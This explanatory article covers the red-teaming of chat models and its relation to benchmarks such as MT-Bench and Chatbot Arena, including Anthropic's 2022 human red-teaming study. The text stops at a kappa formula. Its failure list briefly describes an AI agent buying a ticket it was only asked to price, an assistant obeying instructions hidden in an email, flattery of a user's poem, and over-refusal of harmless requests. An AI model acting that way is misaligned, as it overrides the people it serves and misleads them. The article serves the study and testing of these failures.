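# Red-teaming of language models and its relation to benchmark scores for chat models

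## What red-teaming and chat benchmarks are

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which an AI model behaves in ways its developer or users would not accept. The model being tested, called the target model, is often a chat model. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, and a chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The developer's own staff, hired specialists or members of the public may do the searching, and another language model can do part of it. The search produces a collection of failures, which the developer then tries to fix.

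A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which anyone can run in the same way on many models. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions from 2023, is a well-known benchmark for chat models. Another language model usually grades how helpful the answers are. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores or by users' votes. Developers commonly use benchmarks and red-teaming on the same model, which can do well on one and badly on the other.

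### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game that it dates to 1812, in which blue stood for Prussia's own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red. In these exercises, people from one's own side played the opponent to find the flaws in a plan before the real opponent did. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams that imitated attackers to find weak points in classified systems.

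Red-teaming came to machine learning from computer security. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, which at first looked for ordinary software vulnerabilities and for ways to fool image classifiers and similar systems (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). OpenAI has brought in outside testers since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). Anthropic and DeepMind published the first large studies of red-teaming on language models the same year.

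After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could attack a language model by typing. Users posted screenshots of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. Their jobs ranged from distinguished engineer to doing inventory at a cannabis farm, and most attacked models out of curiosity or for fun. Formal red teams for language models barely existed yet. Research on the subject grew quickly, from two papers in January 2023 to 57 in February 2024, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025).

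### What people mean by the word

The meaning of "red-teaming" broadened as the term spread. A US executive order of October 2023 relied on red-teaming as a safeguard and defined it. The order is no longer in force (*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, 2024), but the US standards institute, NIST, keeps the core of its definition in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which describes "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) object that such a loose definition doesn't specify which flaws count, who should look for them or what happens to the findings. They surveyed the research literature and six exercises by companies and at a public event, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success.

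Much of the disagreement goes back to computer security, where a red team breaks into systems to steal data or take over a machine. Testers who get a chatbot to say something vile haven't broken into anything. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this kind of prompting to stress-testing software and warns that a definition limited to it leaves out real attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) were also split. Testers at outsourcing firms described themselves as simulated hackers, while others compared the work to moderating online content. In *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, the chip maker NVIDIA keeps both meanings and calls them security red-teaming and content-based red-teaming.

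People also disagree about whether red-teaming can be automated. Inie and colleagues based their definition on what their interviewees did, and describe a manual, non-malicious activity that seeks out a system's limits and depends on people sharing tricks. Ahmad and colleagues count automated attacks too. Another disagreement is over whether the searcher knows beforehand what to look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them saw the work as exploring an endless space of possible prompts. The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as detecting when the model produces content already defined as bad. Majumdar and colleagues want something broader than any of this, a habit of challenging assumptions that starts before anyone builds the system, by asking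 whether the problem needs AI at all.

A broad definition of red-teaming that covers all these activities is workable, but it means that the bare statement that a company red-teamed its model carries almost no information. It could refer to a weekend of prompting by volunteers or to months of work by biologists and network security experts. Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming "security theater" when companies offer it as the answer to every risk. That criticism seems fair for press releases, but it applies less to an exercise whose designers have written down what they tested, with whom, and what they did about the results.

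### An exercise from start to finish

Red-teaming starts with deciding what would count as a failure. For each area of testing, OpenAI's planners ask what the risk is, who would be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. The answers form a threat model, which describes the harm and how it could come about. Microsoft's team starts with a harm that could happen in the world, works backwards to the ways someone might cause it, and skips those that the model is too weak for. For example, the team has no reason to test encoded instructions on a small model that cannot read them.

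As well as a scope, a red-teaming campaign has a harm policy, the developer's written rules on what the model may and may not produce. No such policy is complete. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a campaign, staff sort the findings by whether an existing rule covers them, and that OpenAI then has to decide whether to write a new rule for the uncovered ones or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

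The choice of testers affects which problems red-teaming finds. In the six cases Feffer and colleagues studied, the teams were either hand-picked experts, crowds (paid online workers or visitors to an event), or language models prompted or trained for the job. Crowds with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, and could leave difficult areas untested. Experts test fewer areas in more depth. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and how the model depicted different groups of people.

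Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test, and each has drawbacks. An early version without safeguards shows the worst the model can do, but the public will never use that version, and the findings may be out of date by launch. A version with some safeguards lets testers check refusals while there is still time to improve them. Only the released product shows how all the parts work together, but by then people are already using it.

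Testers then begin their attempts, following instructions that may be open ("find out what is new and worrying here") or may name the harms and the format for reporting them. A tester can write every prompt by hand, let software generate thousands, or write a few good ones and have a model produce variations. Some attempts consist of a single message and others of a long conversation. Single messages are easier to collect and compare, and 19 of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked only with those, although the interviewees thought longer exchanges mattered. Skilled human testers rarely work from a list. In NVIDIA's account, they start a new chat from another angle when they sense a refusal coming, and keep going when they notice the model's answers wavering. This is called adaptive testing because each attempt depends on how the model answered the earlier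 ones.

A chat model's output is partly random, so one try is little evidence of how often the model produces a given kind of response. When Microsoft's team probed an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

A judge then decides how good or how harmful each answer is. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories) or a language model, known as an LLM judge. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) covers a cruder method, searching the answer for words from a list. This takes little compute and is easy to adjust, but it misses anything the list's author did not think of. Bullwinkel and colleagues found LLM judges good enough to spot hate speech or explicit sexual content. For medicine or cybersecurity they called in specialists, because neither the team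 nor a model could tell whether an answer was dangerous or merely sounded so. The attack success rate is the share of attempted goals that the judge counts as achieved.

A useful report contains the exact prompt and answer, the kind of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for the rating. The public may see a selection of these reports in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what to disclose, and found that specific examples of the bad behaviour had been published in only three of the six cases they studied. There are decent reasons to withhold some examples, since malicious users could copy a working jailbreak.

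The problems a red team finds are often fixed by a different team. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams address them. The product teams can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), add a filter, or change the software around it. When testers found a type of wording that got past DALL-E's block on sexual images, OpenAI strengthened the block before releasing the system.

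The last step is to test the model again, because a repair can fail or cause new problems. The most common one is over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lin and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. A developer who only counts successful attacks will miss this problem, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Microsoft put its small Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Majumdar and colleagues regard this loop of tracking, fixing and checking as what distinguishes real red-teaming from red-teaming done for show.

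### The failures testers look for

Seven kinds of failure come up again and again. The examples are deliberately mild.

- Help with wrongdoing: a user asks for a plan to rob a bank, and the model supplies one.
- Hateful or biased text: over many stories about a boss and a secretary, the model makes the boss a man nearly every time.
- Leaked private data: the model reveals a credit card number that it had orders to keep secret. (Contestants at a 2023 hacker conference attempted this with a fake number, CSET reports.)
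- Confident falsehood: the model gives a wrong answer to a maths problem and insists that it is right.
- Flattery of the user, or sycophancy: someone asks for an honest opinion of a limp poem, and the model calls it a masterpiece.
- Instructions hidden in documents, or prompt injection: an assistant summarises a user's email, one message contains text addressed to the assistant, and the assistant obeys the stranger who wrote it.
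- Unwanted actions by agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or a payment system: a user asks for the price of a train ticket, and the agent buys the ticket.

Only some of these need an attacker. The person with the poem and the one asking about train fares are doing nothing unusual. Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately imitate ordinary users as well as hostile ones, and they think harmful output is probably worse when someone comes across it by accident than when the same output follows a deliberate attack. They add that most safety research assumes an attacker. A red team that does the same will spend its time on jailbreaks and may never test ordinary requests, such as asking for an opinion on a poem.

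It also matters whether a fault lies in the model or in the product around it. Ahmad and colleagues use "model" for the trained core and "system" for the core together with the interfaces, data sources, filters and other software that turn it into a product. A false answer to a maths problem is a failure of the model itself and will carry over to every product that uses it. The email case requires both a model that treats a stranger's text as its user's orders and a product that feeds it strangers' text. Other faults have nothing to do with the model. In one operation, Microsoft's team examined an AI video-processing service and found that an outdated component for handling video files let an attacker reach the company's internal resources, a flaw that questioning the model would not have exposed. The repair was to update the component and isolate it from the network.

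The system around a model can also make a product safer than the model alone, when a filter stops an answer before the user sees it or when staff close the accounts of people who misuse the service. The stakes also depend on the use. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using the same model for creative writing, where an invented detail is welcome, and for summarising patients' records, where it could cause injury. A result for the model alone, whether good or bad, therefore can't be assumed to hold for a product without further testing.

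### Average answers and bad cases

A benchmark score is normally an average. The benchmark's designers choose tasks that they hope resemble what users want, a judge marks every answer, and the mean goes on the leaderboard. This works well for comparing models, since each one faces the same questions under the same rule, but poorly for finding rare disasters. If a model scores 9 out of 10 on every question in an 80-question benchmark, replacing one answer with something dreadful that scores 1 lowers the average only to 8.9, a drop that could pass for noise on a leaderboard.

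A benchmark may also miss the failure entirely. Suppose the failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. Eighty questions, even if they are perfectly typical of what people ask, have less than a one per cent chance of triggering it. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce it about a thousand times a day.

Red-teamers try to make a model fail, including in ways that nobody has listed, rather than sampling typical conversations. When testers tried out the speech features of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they found that it would sometimes, unprompted, answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat red-teaming and safety benchmarking (running a fixed set of harmful or delicate requests) as separate jobs because a benchmark can only measure harms that people had already defined when they wrote it.

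Because of this steering, a red team's findings show that certain failures are possible, but not how often an ordinary user would run into them. NVIDIA's researchers are content with showing that a failure is possible, so one occurrence is enough for them. Two teams with different skills, hours and access will also find different failures in the same model, so it would be a mistake to compare two models by the number of failures that separate teams found.

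NVIDIA also points out that a low score on a fixed security test reveals real weaknesses, but a perfect score may only mean that the developer patched the model against the published prompts or trained it on them.

Red-teaming and benchmarks influence each other. After the voice incident, OpenAI built an automatic test that checks whether the model keeps to its assigned voice. Testers of GPT-4 noticed that it could encrypt and decrypt text, and OpenAI followed up with repeatable measurements of that ability. Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning red-teaming findings into repeatable tests, partly because expert testers are expensive and a stored set of prompts can be run again on every new version. Once a test covers a bad case, red-teamers have to look for cases that no test covers yet.

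Within a year of ChatGPT's release, developers were discussing red-teaming and chat benchmarks together. In the 2023 talk *Taming the Wild West of LLMs*, Nazneen Rajani divided chatbot evaluation into three steps. Rajani led research at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets. The first step is to check whether the model follows instructions and gives useful answers, for example when a user wants ideas for New Year's resolutions. MT-Bench and several leaderboards belong to this step. The second step is to check whether the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training, ranks truthful and helpful answers above worse ones. The third step is red-teaming, which Rajani described as crafting prompts that bring out a model's vulnerabilities and emerging capabilities.

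The first step was much more developed than red-teaming. For the first step, Rajani showed MT-Bench and four leaderboards. The slides on red-teaming had two sample prompts and a link to a blog post, and the closing takeaways included a "benchmarking gap" in the assessment of model vulnerabilities.

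## MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena: how a chat model gets its score

LMSYS, a research group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, created MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena in the first half of 2023 to measure differences that the usual benchmarks missed. MMLU, for example, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, barely separated chat models from the raw language models they were built from. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares LLaMA-13B, a raw model from Meta, with Vicuna-13B, a chat model that the group made by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on conversations that users had shared. The two scored 47.0 and 52.1 on MMLU. But when a user asked for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B kept repeating a phrase about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B discussed borrowing costs, grocery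 prices and jobs.

### MT-Bench: 80 questions and 160 grades

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The categories came from two months of requests that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, a post from June 2023. The researchers wrote the questions by hand and gave each one a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 when x is 2, and then for the x that makes the expression zero. (The first answer is zero, so a model that gets it right has already found the second.)

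MT-Bench's software collects a model's answers to both turns of every question. It then sends each answer to GPT-4 with instructions to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, then a grade from 1 to 10. For the second turn, it receives the whole conversation but grades only the second answer. The model's score is the mean of the 160 grades.

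Zheng and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4 two models' answers together and asking which was better. This picks up smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 435 for 30 models. Grading one answer at a time requires fewer judgments, but the grades may shift with a different judge, so scores from different judges shouldn't be compared directly.

LMSYS published scores for 28 chat models in June 2023, next to their MMLU results and their ratings from Chatbot Arena. These six show the range:

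| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena rating | MMLU (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 1227 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 1130 | 70.0 |
| Claude-v1 | 7.90 | 1178 | 75.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 1061 | 52.1 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 930 | 48.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 826 | 47.0 |

On MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B scored nearly four points higher than LLaMA-13B. Models differed more on the follow-up questions. GPT-4 did as well on these as on the first questions, while the smaller Vicuna-7B fell from 6.69 to 5.30.

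A model can raise its MT-Bench score a lot without learning much. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Users also prefer this style, so they benefit from the change, though most of the improvement is in manner.

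### How far to trust the judge

The method depends on GPT-4 grading roughly as people would. To check this, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, which gave about 3,000 votes. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. With ties left out, random verdicts would agree 50% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

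That comparison made LLM judges respectable, but leaving out ties raised the agreement rates, both between GPT-4 and people and among people. It removed cases in which a judge saw no difference, as well as those in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. These made up about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With them included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in strength. It was close to 100% for a strong model against a weak one, but about 70% for models of similar strength, and people usually consult a leaderboard to compare models that are similar.

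The researchers then looked for particular biases. To test whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. In three cases out of four, Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first. The remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. This bias doesn't affect MT-Bench scores, because the judge sees one model at a time.

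Bias toward longer answers was harder to correct. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. The standard prompt for comparing answers already includes an instruction to ignore length, and the only other remedy Zheng and colleagues offer is a stronger judge.

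As a judge, GPT-4 can misgrade maths questions that it answers correctly when asked directly. One such question asks for the total price of 5 books at $20, 3 at $30 and 2 at $45, which is $280. When GPT-4 had to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it worked through the sum, arrived at $295 and declared the second answer correct. Across 20 such trials on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut it to 3.

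Model judges might also prefer their own writing. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether judges prefer their own answers.

Agreement with people is a weak standard when questions are hard, because people make mistakes too. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore tested judges in *JudgeBench* on 350 pairs of answers, one objectively right and the other containing a subtle error. Many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, and the researchers kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which made the set especially hard for GPT-4o. Still, the result means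 that a judge can closely match human taste and be of little use for checking difficult reasoning.

These problems have persisted since 2023. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *FairJudge* that LLM judges still react to order, length and formatting, and that a judge can grade answer A higher than answer B but then choose B in a direct comparison. They trained a judge to resist this, and it agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, against 72.8% for the best general-purpose model they tried, though they tried no current leading models. Judges do better on narrower questions. In *LUDIUS* (November 2026), a benchmark of how models behave as robots around people, an LLM judge checked specific requirements and agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of them, roughly as often as the people agreed with one another.

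### One terrible answer in 160

MT-Bench grades both turns of its 80 questions and averages the 160 grades, so one terrible answer lowers the score half as much as it would with 80 grades. A model with 159 grades of 9 and a single grade of 1 scores 1,432 / 160 = 8.95 instead of 9.00. That 0.05-point loss equals the gap between Claude-v1 and the smaller Claude-instant-v1 in the June 2023 table.

Even this small drop assumes that the judge notices the harm. The grading prompt doesn't list harm among the qualities to consider, so a clear, accurate and detailed answer to a dangerous request could earn a high grade. None of the eight categories is meant to test such requests. Zheng and colleagues write that their work "largely neglects safety". They add that honesty and harmlessness matter too, and expect that similar methods could measure them with a modified judge prompt.

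To measure harm, the benchmark would need both a new judge prompt and requests likely to elicit harmful answers, since questions about Hawaii and polynomials would elicit very few. Red teams look for such requests. Grading harm also has its own difficulties, and researchers have to test separately whether safety rises along with helpfulness.

### Chatbot Arena: ratings from votes

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask the questions and judge the answers. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and can continue the conversation until one answer seems better. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and the operators filter out conversations that mention a model's or company's name. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues,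 *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Contrary Research, an investor's research site, put the total at more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025.

Chatbot Arena scores models with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, because counting wins would be unfair when some models face stronger opponents than others. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the method back to 1929, and it also underlies chess ratings. Each chat model has a strength, expressed as a positive number. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then A wins with probability a / (a + b). A model of strength 3 would beat a model of strength 1 three times out of four.

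The published rating is a logarithm of the strength, so that a gap of a given number of points always stands for the same odds. On the usual chess scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

In June 2023, GPT-4 had a rating of 1227 and Vicuna-13B, a small free model, had 1061. The gap is 166 points, and 10^(−166/400) is about 0.385, so the formula gives GPT-4 a 1 / 1.385 = 72% chance of winning a vote between the two, and Vicuna-13B a 28% chance.

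Chatbot Arena first ranked models by Elo ratings, which go up or down after every contest, as in chess. Chiang and colleagues later switched to calculating all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. This gives better estimates and a margin of error for each one. In their ranking, a model drops a place only for each rival whose whole error range lies above its own.

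Visitors keep bringing new questions, so developers can't simply train a model on the test, as they could with a fixed list. The ratings also have no ceiling. But rare disasters barely change a rating based on votes, just as they barely change an average grade. If a model loses one extra vote in a thousand because of a shocking answer, its rating against an equal opponent falls by less than one point. Voters also weren't looking for such answers. An automatic filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe, but Chiang and colleagues used it to prevent misuse of the site, not to test how models responded.

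### Running out of room

MT-Bench left little room for higher scores from the start. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 in the first table, so any better model had to fit into roughly the last point of the scale, with GPT-4 as the judge. LMSYS planned a version with 1,000 questions, but Arena-Hard took over much of MT-Bench's role. Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 harder requests of the kind that Arena visitors send, and its LLM judge writes its own answer before comparing those of the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard scores and Arena ratings. AlpacaEval, another early test with an LLM judge, gained a version that corrects for answer length.

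Chatbot Arena had the opposite problem. It became so important to developers that they began preparing for it.

### The 2025 dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it had tuned a version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, specifically for the Arena, according to Surge AI. A user who asked that version for the time would get bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, because voters had often preferred an impressive-looking answer to a correct one. Surge AI sells data graded by its own workers, so it has an interest in showing that unpaid voters do poor work. But Tan and colleagues had made a similar point about hard questions, where people may prefer the more plausible or simply the longer answer.

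Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, made a broader complaint later that month. They found from records of about two million contests that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and then published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

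Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score reflects the model's true strength plus some luck, since it depends on which visitors turned up and what they asked. The highest of 27 scores will usually belong to a version that was lucky. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

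How much a company can gain from testing several versions is less clear. Using simulation, the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and at about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It added that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, that any developer could test versions in advance, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

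The point about margins of error is true, but it doesn't address the complaint, because choosing the higher of two noisy scores is how the inflation arises. New votes correct for luck, since a version that won by chance will drift back to its true rating. They don't correct for a version that wins because it suits Arena voters, and the two sides disagree about what the leaderboard is for. Arena considers it a good thing if its votes help a developer find the version that people like best. Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, which means getting better at the test without getting better at the task. When they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the experiment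 doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found Arena's first public response disappointing. Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison pointed out that this skips the main issue, since a company that can test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores has a strong incentive to game the rankings. Publishing all the scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would remove most of that incentive, but Arena didn't include this in its list of planned changes.

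### Chat leaderboards in late 2026

The site, now called Arena, also ranks image and code models, and the top scores in its chat table have become very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points, followed by two other Gemini 4 models with 1520 and 1513 and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1511. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. Seventh and tenth place were two points apart.

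On the chess rating scale, a 24-point lead over seventh place gives the top model a 53% chance of winning a vote between the two. The gaps between neighbouring models are often smaller than the margins of error. In a September table from IT之家, the first two models had 1507 and 1505 points, with margins of 5 and 4, even though the second had collected more than 72,000 votes. The site's reports regularly note that the votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

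In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google introduced *Humanity’s First Exam*, which tests how reliably a model manages easy tasks, whereas most benchmarks test how hard a task it can manage. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

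The exam has 544 questions, made up of 136 originals and three close variants of each. The researchers wrote simple questions as candidate originals and tried each one four times on five models. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and the mistake would strike people as absurd. This resembles red-teaming, except that the failures are harmless and the questions then become a fixed test.

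The five best of 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This kind of drop is easy to underestimate, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

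All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

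## Anthropic's 2022 study: people attacking a chat model by hand

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people to make its chat models misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues described the exercise in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and released all 38,961 attacks. A similar, earlier public collection held about 5,000 conversations with much smaller models.

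### Who attacked, and how

Of the 324 testers, all based in the US, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 came from Upwork, a site for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, which the researchers estimated was at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects what they thought to try.

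The researchers told testers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive or harmful things. They suggested some topics and asked people to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one subject per conversation. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Each tester wrote a short description of their plan before starting.

The tester then typed a message, and the model produced two answers. The tester picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Showing two answers raised the chance of catching a harmful one, and each choice recorded which answer the tester found worse. The researchers asked for four exchanges, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, the tester rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

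The software assigned models at random, so testers didn't know which model they were talking to, and a model could get the most skilled attackers only by chance. The researchers also adjusted for each tester's skill, the harmfulness of the plan and the hiring platform, and their main results held.

### Twelve models

The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. At each size there were four kinds:

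- Plain: a language model that reads one sample conversation before the user's message, just enough to make it reply like an assistant.
- Prompted: the same model, after reading 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- Best of 16, or rejection sampling: the prompted model writes 16 answers, a second model ranks them by harmlessness, and the tester sees only the top two.
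- Feedback-trained: the prompted model after further training to write answers that the second model scores highly. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The second model is a preference model, a type of reward model that learns from people's choices between answers, in this case the testers' choices about harm. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, targeted the largest prompted model, because Anthropic needed many comparisons to train the preference model. Testers attacked each of the other eleven models about 1,100 to 3,100 times.

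### What made a model harder to attack

Ganguli and colleagues measured success by the tester's own rating and by the preference model's score for the worst answer in the conversation. Testers succeeded about 35% of the time by their own ratings. The best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack, although the largest feedback-trained model matched them on the preference model's score.

The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the 14 sample conversations had clearly reduced toxic output in their earlier tests, which used a fixed set of prompts. They suspect that fixed prompts are less hostile than what people write when they are trying to cause trouble. The result is an early example of a safeguard that did well on a benchmark but made no measurable difference against human attackers.

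The study's best-known finding is that larger feedback-trained models are harder to attack, while size makes no difference for the other three kinds. But this pattern appears only in the preference model's scores, and the testers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Anthropic had trained the feedback-trained models to earn high harmlessness scores, and a larger model may just be better at earning them. The evidence that size helps is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

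Even the best-protected models sometimes gave very harmful answers. In two published examples, one from a best-of-16 model and one from a feedback-trained model, the assistant went along with a harmful request at first and drew back only later.

### Which harms came up

Three reviewers read each of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, half of them on the largest prompted model and half on the largest feedback-trained model. They labelled each attack with up to two of 20 topics. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Of these five, attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such requests are subtler.

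The researchers also mapped the whole collection, placing similar conversations close together. On the map, requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. According to an Anthropic policy memo, testers also judged attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving digital piracy. In one cluster of 916 attacks, testers asked for personal information. Some of the addresses the models supplied were made up, but the researchers still removed anything resembling personal data before publication.

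These counts show what people tried, not where the models were weakest. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. In informal experiments, Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the collection. Some workers reused one template with different words filled in, which is understandable because they were paid per task. Reviewers often used the label "Other", so the list of 20 harms was incomplete.

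### Did the attack work?

The same reviewers rated each attack's success on the 0 to 4 scale. To measure how well the ratings matched, Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

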